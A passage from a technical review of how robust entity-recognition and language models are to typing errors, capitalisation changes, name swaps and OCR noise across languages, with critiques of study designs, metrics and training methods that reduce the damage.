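| Capitalisation | 0.9 | 11.3 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| Spelling | 4.3 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 11.4 |
| Negation | 4.8 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Average of all 17 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 13.0 |

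The largest values come from names and cultural terms of regions such as Africa and Central Asia. In most of these cases the new names were easier to find than the originals, so the top row mainly shows improvements. The capitalisation row is more informative because it suggests that large language models also use capitals as a clue to English names. BERT's 0.9 would make sense if the model was uncased.

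Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are less robust on this task than other language models. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 do have higher figures, but the figures are high for almost every type of alteration. DeepSeek R1 never falls below 8.2, and it reaches 15.2 for negation, which should have little effect on where the names are. A model whose answers to the same sentence vary between runs would produce this pattern even if nothing were altered. Submitting each original sentence twice would show how much of U is ordinary variation, and without that control the conclusion about reasoning models is doubtful.

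Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Universal Information Extraction*, tested more models, including eight open and six closed language models. They took 1,000 sentences from CoNLL-2003, WikiANN and ACE 2005, and their examples are all in English. They used GPT-4 to replace names, change up to four context words or extend the sentence, and simple rules to add typing errors or remove capitals. Language models withstood some of these changes better than older extraction systems, but both lost a lot of accuracy.

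Two details of the design affect the typing-error results in opposite directions. The rule alters only words of more than six letters in sentences of more than eight words, and Zhu and colleagues kept in the test set the sentences it could not alter, which makes the measured drop smaller. They also score entities by position, and the rule doesn't seem to exempt names, which could exaggerate the drop. A model that corrected an altered name, such as a misspelled "Baghdad", could lose the point.

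### Typing errors in several languages

The broadest multilingual evidence on generative models comes from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. Their program, MulTypo, imitates typing on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It replaces a letter with a neighbouring key, inserts or deletes one, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. The chance of picking a word w with |w| letters is:

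P(w) = √|w| / sum of the square roots of all word lengths in the text

The program is 1.5 times as likely to put an error in a nine-letter word as in a four-letter one. It leaves numbers alone, because changing them would change the answer to an arithmetic problem. In every language they rated except Arabic, human judges found its errors more natural than those of a program that ignored the keyboard.

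Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. The table shows the relative drop in the average score when the number of errors equals 10% of the number of words. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
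| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

They conclude that models are more robust in languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin script. Hindi fits this conclusion in all three model families, but other languages fit it less well. Greek did as well as German or French in two families, and English performance dropped more than Russian in Qwen3. Russian had the largest drop in the other two families despite having plenty of training data. The set of tasks also varies by language, and some tasks are much more sensitive to errors than others, so the mix of tasks may explain part of the difference.

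The tasks are judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering two kinds of multiple-choice question, solving mathematical problems and translating. None is sequence labelling. The results are good evidence that typing errors harm small generative models in many languages, and a reason to expect that they would also harm entity extraction in Hindi. They don't show how large that harm would be or which language would be most affected.

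The languages could even rank differently in entity extraction. Correcting a misspelt word helps a model answer a multiple-choice question, but exact matching marks an extracted name wrong if the model has corrected its spelling. If models correct English spelling best, they might be penalised most often in English. MulTypo also omits Chinese, because Chinese input methods produce different errors.

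### Models that accept any entity type

Another group of models accepts any entity type but does not generate text. GLiNER and its relatives are encoders that read a sentence together with a list of types written in ordinary words, such as "person" or "building". They consider every stretch of text up to a maximum length and compare its vector k with the vector q of each type:

score = k · q

Another function turns the score into a probability, and the model labels the stretch as an entity if that probability exceeds a threshold. Because such a model outputs a position in the sentence, it can't accidentally correct a name.

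Golde and colleagues trained a model of this kind, OTTER, on text in 91 languages that larger models had labelled. It averaged 0.489 on the seven datasets, against 0.431 for the best multilingual GLiNER they tested, and came close to Qwen3 at about a ninetieth of the size. One of the seven, MultiCoNER v2, includes artificial typing errors in some languages, but the score for it doesn't separate clean sentences from noisy ones, so it doesn't show how much those errors cost OTTER. While developing the model, Golde and colleagues found that the best threshold differs between languages:

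| Language | Word pieces per character | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| German | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Arabic | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Hindi | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Japanese | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| Chinese | 1.18 | 0.30 |

Their explanation is that more pieces create more candidate spans for each entity, which divides the probability among them and lowers the score of the right one. The trend is clear, but it is based on eight languages, and Hindi and Chinese don't fit the order exactly.

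Counting pieces per character also exaggerates the difference between scripts, because Chinese needs fewer characters for the same name. At these rates, "Delhi" would come to about 1.3 pieces and 德里 to 2.4, a ratio of less than two, whereas the per-character rates in the table differ by a factor of more than four. Another possible cause is that the models in this comparison learned the task from English data alone, so they may have been less confident in Japanese and Chinese. Golde and colleagues found that the best threshold shifts with the languages in the training data.

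Whatever the cause, the threshold matters for robustness tests. Typing errors split words into more pieces, so by the same reasoning they could push a correct entity below a fixed threshold. The resulting drop in performance would partly reflect where the developer set the threshold for that language. OTTER uses 0.3 for all languages, which is well below the best value for English and equal to the best value for Chinese, so the scores of English names might be able to fall further before the model misses them. Testing altered text at several thresholds would show whether this happens.

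### Evidence on current models

GPT-5, from August 2025, seems to be the newest model with published entity-recognition scores for separate kinds of change to the input, and those scores are for English. Llama 2 and Falcon date from 2023. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested Falcon and BLOOM, a model from 2022, on real spelling errors. Results from any of these models are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

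Research from 2026 covers newer models but does not directly test how altered text affects entity extraction. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typing errors and changed spacing in prompts lower even the largest models' accuracy by several points, and that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open models did. It tests prompts in general and gives no figure for entities. *Universal NER v2* compares language models with encoders on names in many languages, but uses unaltered text.

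In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) provide the closest multilingual test, which covers the detection of personal information such as names and addresses. Their 13,427 artificial records span 25 languages and nine scripts. They control features of each record, including its format, length, density of personal details and whether it mixes languages. The five systems they evaluated include GLiNER, GPT-4.1 and the 2026 model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

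This design can show which conditions are associated with failures, but it varies them between records rather than comparing a sentence with an altered version of itself. The evaluation also uses a sample of 1,000 records, about 40 per language. With about 24 entities per record on average, this is enough for a rough score in each language but leaves few examples of any one condition in a language such as Hindi.

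## Training methods that reduce the damage

Developers can make a tagger more robust by changing its training data, its training objective or the units into which it splits text. Most published methods raise scores on the kind of noise that appeared in training. Few experiments test whether the gain extends to other kinds of noise, and almost none test whether robustness learned in one language transfers to another.

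### Adding altered sentences to the training data

The simplest method is to alter labelled sentences, keep their labels and add the altered copies to the training data. Using it in a new language requires labelled text and a resource for altering that text, such as a list of names, a masked language model or a keyboard layout. For lower-casing, which Mayhew and colleagues used, the only resource needed is a rule for changing case.

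Srinivasan and Vajjala tried two versions of this method on the test sets in which they had masked context words and shuffled names, training on 60% of each altered set and testing on the other 40%. In the first version, they fine-tuned the existing tagger on only the altered sentences for four epochs (passes through the data), which is possible without the tagger's original training data. In the second, they trained a new tagger for six epochs on the original training data plus the altered sentences. The table gives strict micro F1, and the last two columns are averages over ten random seeds. The English and German data come from CoNLL-2003 and the Hindi from MultiCoNER.

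| Language | Test text | Before | Fine-tuned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Original | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| English | Altered | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| German | Original | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| German | Altered | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Hindi | Original | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Hindi | Altered | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Retraining and fine-tuning both helped on altered text in all three languages. Retraining was significantly better than fine-tuning in German and Hindi, which the two authors suggest may be because the original taggers were weaker in those languages.

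However, retraining helped at least as much on the original text as on the altered text. It beat fine-tuning by 5 points on original sentences and 4 on altered ones in German, and by 6 and 3 in Hindi. Retraining seems to have improved the tagger in general rather than made it less sensitive to alterations. In Hindi, fine-tuning shrank the gap between original and altered text from 14 points to 9, while retraining shrank it only to 12. Retraining on the original data alone, with the same settings, would have shown how much the altered sentences contributed.

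### Names and sentences already seen in training

The 60/40 split creates another problem because both parts come from one test set. Srinivasan and Vajjala report the split, the number of seeds and the significance test, but not whether they kept names in the training part out of the test part, or which sentences the "original" scores cover. They don't list overlap between the two parts among the study's limitations.

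The 60% used for training and the 40% used for evaluation probably share names, because shuffling moved names around within the test set and news reports repeat them. The same footballer could easily appear in both parts, and a tagger that memorised his name during training would then look more robust in the evaluation.

The original test sentences may overlap even more with the training data. If those scores cover the whole test set, about 60% of its sentences had near-copies there, with different names and a few different context words. Yet the English score on original text fell by a point, and in German, fine-tuning on the same kind of near-copies added only one point. Overlap therefore doesn't explain the large gains from retraining on original text. It is unknown how much overlap contributed to the gains on altered text.

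The "before" scores are also identical to the published scores for the complete altered sets, so they apparently cover more sentences than the "after" scores. In Hindi, 40% of the altered set is only 320 sentences, so the selection of sentences could shift the score by a few points.

Srinivasan and Vajjala say the method needs no additional manual labels, but the altered sentences got their labels from the test set, which a developer would normally keep for testing. Altering sentences from the training set would avoid both this problem and the overlap. The experiment also does not show whether the gains extend to other alterations, although the Faker and paraphrased sets were already available to test this.

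Developers can also train on sentences generated by a search-based attack. Jin and colleagues report that this raised F1 by 8% on CoNLL-2003 and 18% on OntoNotes. These gains were presumably measured on attacked sentences, since their tagger's F1 on unaltered CoNLL text was already 98%. Their method needs a tool that links names to Wikidata, a language model that fills in missing words and an encoder that compares sentences, so it would be much harder to use in a language with few such tools.

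### Training only on noisy text

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM on WikiANN sentences with artificial keyboard errors in place of the clean sentences, then tested it on both kinds. The table lists F1 in points for training on clean data, then for training on noisy data.

| Language | Clean test text | Noisy test text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.68 → 43.45 | 39.56 → 40.09 | 6.12 → 3.36 |
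| Spanish | 66.39 → 64.41 | 56.75 → 59.49 | 9.64 → 4.92 |
| French | 62.23 → 60.01 | 53.05 → 54.68 | 9.18 → 5.33 |

In English, the gap between clean and noisy scores nearly halved, mostly because the clean score fell by 2.23 points. The noisy score rose by only 0.53 points, so better performance on noisy text accounts for 19% of the narrowing, compared with 58% in Spanish and 42% in French. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that lower clean scores explain part of the narrowing, but they label all of it an improvement in their table.

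Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much of the text is noisy. If a share q of the text is as noisy as the test set, noisy training pays off roughly when:

q > loss on clean text / (loss on clean text + gain on noisy text)

This gives 81% for English, 42% for Spanish and 58% for French. These figures are approximate because F1 scores on two sets of sentences don't average exactly. Few users of an English tagger have text that is four-fifths noisy. Choosing another model would have helped far more, because mBERT scored about 80 on the same noisy English test without any noisy training.

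Because the training and test errors came from the same program, the experiment can't show whether the gain extends to other errors. The researchers also describe mixing all the languages in one training set, so the experiment can't show whether training on errors in Spanish text helps with French.

### Pairing clean and noisy sentences

Keeping the clean text in training avoids most of this loss. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, gave a tagger each sentence x together with a noisy copy x̃. They made the copies by inserting, deleting or replacing characters at random, with all three kinds of edit equally likely. They then compared two objectives, in which L is the usual training loss, y is the correct label sequence and α sets the weight of the noisy copy:

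augmentation loss = L(x, y) + α L(x̃, y)

stability loss = L(x, y) + α Σᵢ KL(P(yᵢ | x) ‖ P(yᵢ | x̃))

The augmentation loss trains the tagger to label both copies correctly. The stability loss instead trains it to give each word i the same label probabilities in both copies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ / Qⱼ)

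Suppose the tagger gives "Baghdad" a 0.9 probability of being a location and 0.1 of being an organisation, but 0.6 and 0.4 when the name is misspelt. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It would be zero if the misspelling did not change the probabilities.

For testing, Namysl and colleagues used different noise from the random edits in training. They applied the typical errors of a real OCR program and two published collections of misspellings. These are the F1 scores without and with the augmentation loss, which usually did slightly better than the stability loss:

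| Dataset | Word vectors | Clean | OCR errors | Misspellings A | Misspellings B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English CoNLL | Flair | 0.921 → 0.926 | 0.764 → 0.848 | 0.751 → 0.836 | 0.876 → 0.905 |
| English CoNLL | BERT | 0.909 → 0.908 | 0.682 → 0.793 | 0.657 → 0.754 | 0.851 → 0.862 |
| German CoNLL | Flair | 0.861 → 0.865 | 0.669 → 0.759 | 0.781 → 0.832 | 0.807 → 0.840 |
| GermEval (German) | Flair | 0.851 → 0.848 | 0.586 → 0.720 | 0.680 → 0.786 | 0.686 → 0.816 |

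Scores on noisy text rose in every case, mostly by 3 to 13 points, and scores on clean text barely changed. In English, training on the OCR program's own error pattern was at most slightly better than training on random edits. This is good evidence that robustness to one kind of character error can extend to another.

Eger and Benz found much less transfer between attacks in their part-of-speech experiments, where training on one attack improved accuracy under a different one by only about 1 point. Their attacks differed more from one another, with one removing every vowel and another inserting symbols. OCR errors and most misspellings, by contrast, combine the same single-character edits that Namysl and colleagues used in training.

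The method requires only clean labelled text and the language's alphabet, but the tests covered only two languages, both in the Latin script, with a separate tagger for each. In Chinese, random replacement would draw from thousands of characters and rarely produce the look-alike and sound-alike errors that people and scanners make. In Hindi, it could attach vowel signs where no writer would put them. A developer working in either language would probably need a list of plausible errors.

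### Contrastive pretraining

Cooper Stickland and colleagues also paired clean and noisy sentences, but they did so before training the model to label anything. They continued pretraining a multilingual encoder on sentences from Wikipedia's edit history, pairing the versions before and after each edit. They also included sentences by language learners, paired with native speakers' corrections.

The encoder turns each version into a single vector by averaging the vectors of its pieces. A contrastive loss then rewards it for placing the two versions of a sentence close together and unrelated sentences further apart. The full objective also includes the usual task of predicting hidden words, on both versions:

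loss = contrastive loss + hidden-word loss (noisy) + hidden-word loss (original)

After training on labelled English data only, the improved models gained 18.4 points of slot F1 on the noisy MultiATIS++ requests, 8.6 on MultiSNIPS and 2.9 points of entity F1 on WikiANN, averaged over the languages. Not all of this improvement is robustness, since Cooper Stickland and colleagues also report large gains on clean text. Noise had lowered XLM-R's score on MultiATIS++ by only 9.2 points, so if XLM-R is the baseline, the new noisy score is well above the old clean one.

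This experiment comes closest to testing whether robustness transfers between languages, because the labelled training data was all in English. But the edit history was multilingual, so the encoder had probably already seen errors in the test languages. The gains therefore aren't evidence that learning from English errors protects a tagger in Hindi.

The researchers expected English errors to help mainly in languages with similar errors. Their language experts found typing errors and misspellings in many languages, but sound-alike errors only in Chinese, and they considered wrong conversions into Kanji specific to Japanese. The pretraining pairs and the test errors both came mainly from Wikipedia edits, so the results also don't show whether the method helps with errors from other sources, such as OCR.

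For a new language, the method requires a Wikipedia with enough corrections. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues collected 15,000 typing errors from the edit histories in German but only 3,300 in Hindi. They note that editors' corrections rarely involve misspelt names, which may be one reason the gain on WikiANN was so small.

### Adversarial training on word vectors

Another method needs no altered text at all, because it changes the vectors that represent the words. Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, applied it to a recurrent tagger with a CRF layer. Let s be all the word and character vectors of a sentence joined together, y the correct tags and θ the tagger's parameters. At each training step, the method finds the small change η that should increase the loss L the most:

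η = ε g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇ₛ L(θ; s, y)

The gradient g points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and ε sets the size of the change. The tagger then trains on both versions of the sentence:

loss = γ L(θ; s, y) + (1 − γ) L(θ; s + η, y)

They set γ to 0.5, which gives the versions equal weight. For most languages, ε was about 5% of the typical length of s. They also rescaled the vectors to a fixed average size, since the tagger could otherwise make the change negligible by learning very long vectors.

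The method requires only labelled text and a model with gradients, so it could easily be applied to 27 languages. Accuracy rose in all of them, by about 0.25 points on average. The gain averaged 0.35 points in the six languages with the least training data and 0.20 in the others. Finnish gained the most (94.54% to 95.40%) and Italian the least (98.04% to 98.08%). On English CoNLL-2003, entity F1 rose from 0.912 to 0.916.

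All of these scores are for unaltered text, even though the paper's title uses the word "robust". The closest result to a robustness test is accuracy on words absent from the training data, since most misspelt words are absent too. With the method, this accuracy fell from 92.25% to 92.01% in English and rose from 87.64% to 87.92% in French, a difference of one word out of 356 in the French case. Accuracy on the neighbours of unseen words rose by 0.3 points in both languages, so the method may slightly reduce the errors that an unfamiliar word causes in the tagging of nearby words.

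There is also little reason to expect much protection against typing errors, because a misspelling can change a word's vectors by far more than 5%. The experiments support using the method to improve taggers in many languages with little extra computation, especially when training data is scarce, but not to defend against altered text.

### Retrieving related text

Developers often have noisy text with labels but no clean version to pair with it. *Learning Robust Named Entity Recognizers From Noisy Data With Retrieval Augmentation* (Ai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by finding text related to the noisy sentence and giving both to XLM-R, so that the model can use a correctly spelt name in the retrieved text to interpret the misspelt one.

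They searched Wikipedia by matching words and by comparing sentence vectors, and also searched the noisy training set. Like PAI's database search, word matching fails on a misspelt name, although other words in the sentence may still lead to the right article. Because searching is slow, they also trained the model to give similar outputs with and without the retrieved text, so that the trained model could work without a search.

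The experiments cover only English. The table gives F1 at different rates of character noise. The last column shows the results when the correct version of the sentence was supplied as the "retrieved" text.

| Dataset | Noise rate | No retrieval | Best with retrieval | Correct version supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 0% | 0.930 | 0.935 | – |
| CoNLL-2003 | 10% | 0.888 | 0.896 | 0.928 |
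| CoNLL-2003 | 30% | 0.795 | 0.805 | 0.928 |
| W-NUT 2017 | 0% | 0.582 | 0.606 | – |
| W-NUT 2017 | 10% | 0.463 | 0.485 | 0.553 |
| W-NUT 2017 | 30% | 0.247 | 0.289 | 0.539 |

The gains were small, and they are slightly larger than a typical result would be because they are the best from many set-ups. On W-NUT, retrieval helped about as much on clean text as at 10% noise, so it may mainly supply extra information about names. The last column shows that the model could use the right text well, but the search rarely found it.

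Ai and colleagues also tried correcting the spelling first. On CoNLL-2003 with 10% noise, the spellchecker Hunspell lowered F1 from 0.888 to 0.875. Reversing its wrong corrections, which requires the correct text, raised F1 to 0.902. Namysl and colleagues also found that a spellchecker didn't help. The grammar corrector that Náplava and colleagues used did help, so the result seems to depend on how reliably the corrector leaves correct words, including names, unchanged.

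Searching Wikipedia works for a new language only if that language has a large Wikipedia, and many don't. Searching the training set avoids this problem and worked about as well on misspelt text. Ai and colleagues tested misspellings and OCR errors in separate experiments, so their results don't show whether a model trained on one would work on the other.

### Models that read characters or bytes

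Developers can choose a model that processes units smaller than subwords instead of training one to cope with broken subwords. Namysl and colleagues compared Flair, whose language model processes text one character at a time, with BERT, which uses subwords, on English NER. Without noisy training, OCR errors lowered F1 by 16 points with Flair and 23 with BERT. Flair also did better after noisy training. They trained only the layers above BERT, so a fully fine-tuned BERT might have done better.

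The more recent *TokSuite* compares 14 language models that have about a billion parameters each and differ only in their tokenisers. Native speakers altered questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, for example by typing Turkish on an English keyboard, which turns *ş* into *s*. The model that processed text byte by byte was among the most robust. It was trained on only about 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 471 for the model with Gemma 2's tokeniser, because each byte counted as a token towards the same training budget. Noise still did more damage outside English. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results don't show how well a byte-level tagger would find a misspelt name.

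A byte-level model needs no new vocabulary for a new language, but sequence length varies by script. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, "Delhi" takes 5 bytes, the Chinese 德里 takes 6 and the Hindi दिल्ली takes 18. Hindi text therefore makes much longer sequences, which take more computation. Bytes are also unlikely to help as much with typical Chinese errors. The first characters of 山西 (Shanxi) and 陕西 (Shaanxi), for example, sound similar but have no byte in common.

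Byte-level input may improve transfer between languages. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte-level model trained mostly on English outscored a subword model on a multilingual knowledge test, by about 3 points on average in Germanic languages and 4 in Romance ones. Shared spelling patterns are a plausible reason and could also help a tagger, but the test did not involve tagging or noisy text.

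The closest result for tagging is in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026), where a character-level model reached an entity F1 of 0.70. The study argues that such models cope better with spelling variation in languages with many word endings. Even if that is right, a subword tagger that starts at 0.90 would have to lose 20 points to noise before it scored as low as the character-level model's 0.70. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared byte-level and subword taggers on the same misspelt names in several languages.

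## Comparing robustness between languages

Two studies added typing errors to text in several languages and reached opposite conclusions about English. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found that the errors harmed model performance most in English. Zhao and colleagues, whose program MulTypo imitates typing on each language's keyboard, found that the errors did the least harm, or nearly the least, in English. The disagreement has more to do with how each study made its errors and calculated their effect than with English itself.

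### Nine models and two kinds of noise

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned nine models on three tasks in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish. The models were mBERT, XLM-R, BLOOM, Falcon and five sizes of mT5, a multilingual encoder-decoder model from Google. The tasks were entity recognition on WikiANN, recognising what a voice assistant's user wants, and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

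For the last two tasks they used real errors from Wikipedia's edit history. Their error dictionary had too few misspelt names for WikiANN, where some sentences are only two or three words long and most words are names, so they simulated keyboard errors there instead, using the text-altering program NLPAug. The entity results therefore cover only artificial errors, although the paper's title refers to "real-world" noise. The noisy entity test also leaves out Hindi, perhaps because NLPAug had no Hindi keyboard layout.

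Each model was trained on all the languages together. In the entity task, each of the five languages supplied 20,000 training and 10,000 test sentences, so differences in the tagger or in the amount of labelled data can't explain differences between languages. Few other studies in this field control for both.

### One table, several rankings

The WikiANN results, averaged over languages, show how much depends on the choice of measure. Besides the absolute and relative drops, the table gives the growth in error:

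growth in error = (clean F1 − noisy F1) / (100 − clean F1)

When F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100, 100 − F1 is the number of false positives and false negatives per 100 entities, counting both the entities the model predicts and those in the gold annotation.

| Model | Clean F1 | Noisy F1 | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 90.17 | 86.29 | 3.9 | 4.3% | 39% |
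| XLM-R | 88.23 | 84.80 | 3.4 | 3.9% | 29% |
| mT5, 300 million | 38.10 | 36.09 | 2.0 | 5.3% | 3% |
| mT5, 580 million | 48.29 | 46.14 | 2.2 | 4.5% | 4% |
| mT5, 1.2 billion | 52.61 | 50.55 | 2.1 | 3.9% | 4% |
| mT5, 3.7 billion | 48.79 | 46.22 | 2.6 | 5.3% | 5% |
| mT5, 13 billion | 45.20 | 43.26 | 1.9 | 4.3% | 4% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 50.67 | 45.98 | 4.7 | 9.3% | 10% |
| BLOOM, 7 billion | 58.11 | 49.79 | 8.3 | 14.3% | 20% |

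The largest mT5 has the smallest absolute drop, half the size of mBERT's, but their relative drops are the same. Measured by growth in error, mBERT is the worst of the nine models and mT5 appears almost unaffected. mBERT is still the better choice for finding names in badly typed text, because its score on noisy text is about twice as high as mT5's.

The relative drop in F1 is the easiest measure to interpret. If noise turns a fixed share of the correct answers into errors and the number of predictions stays the same, F1 falls by that share, whatever the clean score. By this measure, mBERT and the largest mT5 each lost about one correct answer in 23 to noise. The growth in error is useful to someone who corrects a tagger's output by hand, because mBERT's 39% means roughly 39% more corrections. But it makes good taggers look less robust, because they start with few errors and even a few more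 are a large percentage increase.

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues rank models by absolute drop in score, averaged over all tasks and languages, and conclude that mT5 models are generally the most robust and that the 13-billion-parameter version is the most robust of all. The evidence for this largest mT5 is good in natural language inference, where it started with higher accuracy than mBERT and lost less (87.25% to 82.88%, compared with 77.07% to 70.60% for mBERT). Its small absolute drop in entity recognition mostly reflects a low starting score of 45 on WikiANN. A model this strong at inference should score higher, so something in the set-up probably held it back. One possible cause is the learning rate, which was the same for all nine models on this task but varied between models on the others.

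The paper also describes the smallest mT5 as the most vulnerable of the five, but its averages put that model second best, with a gap of 2.47 points, and the 580-million-parameter version last, with 2.95. The finding that BLOOM and Falcon are weak at entity recognition is firmer, because they come last in both absolute and relative terms.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking of languages. These are mBERT's scores:

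| Language | Clean F1 | Noisy F1 | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.67 | 79.87 | 4.8 | 5.7% | 31% |
| French | 91.37 | 87.19 | 4.2 | 4.6% | 48% |
| Spanish | 92.40 | 88.57 | 3.8 | 4.1% | 50% |
| German | 89.73 | 86.12 | 3.6 | 4.0% | 35% |
| Turkish | 92.66 | 89.72 | 2.9 | 3.2% | 40% |

English is the least robust language by the first two measures and the most robust by the third. Readers can calculate all three if a study publishes the clean and noisy scores for each language.

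### Does English suffer most?

The evidence that performance drops most in English comes mainly from natural language inference, where English had the largest drop in all nine models, though German tied with it in Falcon. mBERT, for example, lost 10.6 points in English and between 3.0 and 8.1 in the other languages. In entity recognition, English had the largest absolute drop in only five models. French had the largest drop in three, and BLOOM lost less in English than in Spanish or French.

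Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest an explanation for the inference result, which is that the English sentences received more noise and worse noise. Their rule allowed up to 20% of the words in a sentence to change, with a maximum of four, but a word could change only if the error dictionary contained it. They counted the altered words by part of speech in four languages. Dividing those counts by the 5,010 test items gives a rough correction:

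| Language | Altered words per item | Altered nouns, verbs and names per item | mBERT's drop in points | Drop per altered noun, verb or name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.8 | 2.0 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| Spanish | 3.2 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| French | 3.5 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| German | 3.4 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

In English, about half of the altered words were nouns, verbs or names. In the other three languages the share was 29% to 37%, and errors fell much more often on articles such as *der* or *la*, which matter less to the meaning. After the correction for this difference, English is level with French and German, and Spanish is worst. The calculation shows that the original ranking could come entirely from the noise, but it can't establish a new one, because it assumes that every altered noun, verb or name does the same damage and that other altered words do none.

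Another explanation is that English scores fell further because they started higher. Cooper Stickland and colleagues had proposed this for a similar pattern in their results, and Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues accept it. It can't be the whole reason, because mBERT's relative drop in inference was also largest in English (13%, compared with 10% in Spanish). On WikiANN it doesn't apply to mBERT and XLM-R, whose clean scores were lowest in English.

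Zhao and colleagues ran their tests with MulTypo, which doesn't use an error dictionary, so English could not get extra errors from having a richer one. English had the smallest relative drop in two of their three model families but not in Qwen3, which fits poorly with their statement that English is consistently the most robust.

The models also differed in how they learned their tasks. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned their models on equal amounts of text in each language, which should reduce any advantage English has from pretraining. Zhao and colleagues gave general-purpose models a prompt with three examples, so that advantage remained.

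Zhao and colleagues added both MulTypo's errors and the Wikipedia errors to the same tasks in English, German, French and Hindi, and tested one Gemma model on them. But they published only averages over the four languages. Separate scores would have shown whether changing the source of the errors is enough to move English from one end of the ranking to the other. Neither study shows that taggers handle misspelt names worse, or better, in English than in other languages.

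### Conditions for a fair comparison

Each of these conditions rules out a particular mistake:

| Condition | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| One model, with the same amount of training data in each language | Treating a difference between taggers as a difference between languages |
| The same noise rate per entity | Calling a language fragile because more of its names contained errors |
| A count of the sentences that changed | Comparing drops that unaltered sentences have diluted by different amounts |
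| Checks by native speakers | Blaming the model for sentences that no longer make sense |
| Labels of similar quality | Marking correct answers wrong more often in one language |
| Scores for each language beside the average | Missing a failure in one language, or comparing averages over different tasks |
| Confidence intervals over sentences and training runs | Treating chance as a difference |

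In Srinivasan and Vajjala's German results, one tagger lost far more performance on one dataset than on the other, which shows why the first condition is not enough without the fifth.

Noise per entity can be matched across languages in two ways. The first is to control how many names contain errors by putting exactly one error into the same share of names in every language. However, one error changes more of a short Chinese name than of most names written in an alphabet. The second is to change the same share of characters in each name, which is impossible for very short names. A study can use the first method and also report the average share of characters changed. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues report noise by word (8% in German and 10% to 11% in the other four languages of the entity test) but don't separate names from other words.

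Their counts also show why the number of changed sentences matters. The Spanish entity test has 10,000 sentences and 7,244 altered words, so at least 28% of its sentences did not change at all. The figure is also 28% in French, 21% in German and 18% in English and Turkish. If c is the share of sentences that changed, then roughly:

measured drop = c × drop on the changed sentences

mBERT's drops were 4.8 points in English and 4.2 in French, but dividing each by the number of altered words per sentence gives 5.8 points in both languages.

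Native speakers need to check the clean text as well as the noisy text. In one Hindi example from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, machine-translated from an English dataset, the verb in the clean version doesn't agree with "I". In the noisy version, the word for "and" has become the word for "keep", which is an unlikely typing error.

Speakers may also find simulated errors more natural in one language than in another. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge 15 altered sentences per language, the judges accepted an average of 10 in English, 9.4 in Hindi, 8.1 in Greek and 6 in Arabic. The ratings are less reliable for Hindi and Bengali, because only 8 of the 15 Hindi judges and 3 of the 15 Bengali judges were native speakers.

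Poor labels can make a tagger look more robust than it is. If a tenth of the labels are wrong and the tagger gives the right answers there, those answers already count as errors, so noise can't lower the tagger's score on them. Translated text carries a related risk. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks made up of 242 datasets. Of the language-dataset pairs, 56% were translated from English and 36% were written in the language itself.

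Uppadhyay and colleagues also describe a problem that applies mainly to large language models, whose pretraining data may have included the test set. One way they detect this is to reword each test item and check whether the model does worse. Robustness studies measure the same drop but attribute it to fragility. A model that has memorised the original sentences will have an inflated clean score and a larger drop, and this may happen most often in English. On three tests of paraphrase and arithmetic, models picked out the original wording from near-copies more often in English than in other languages. However, the detection methods may work less well in languages with little text, and none of the datasets was for entity recognition. Testing on new sentences would avoid the problem.

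### What an average can hide

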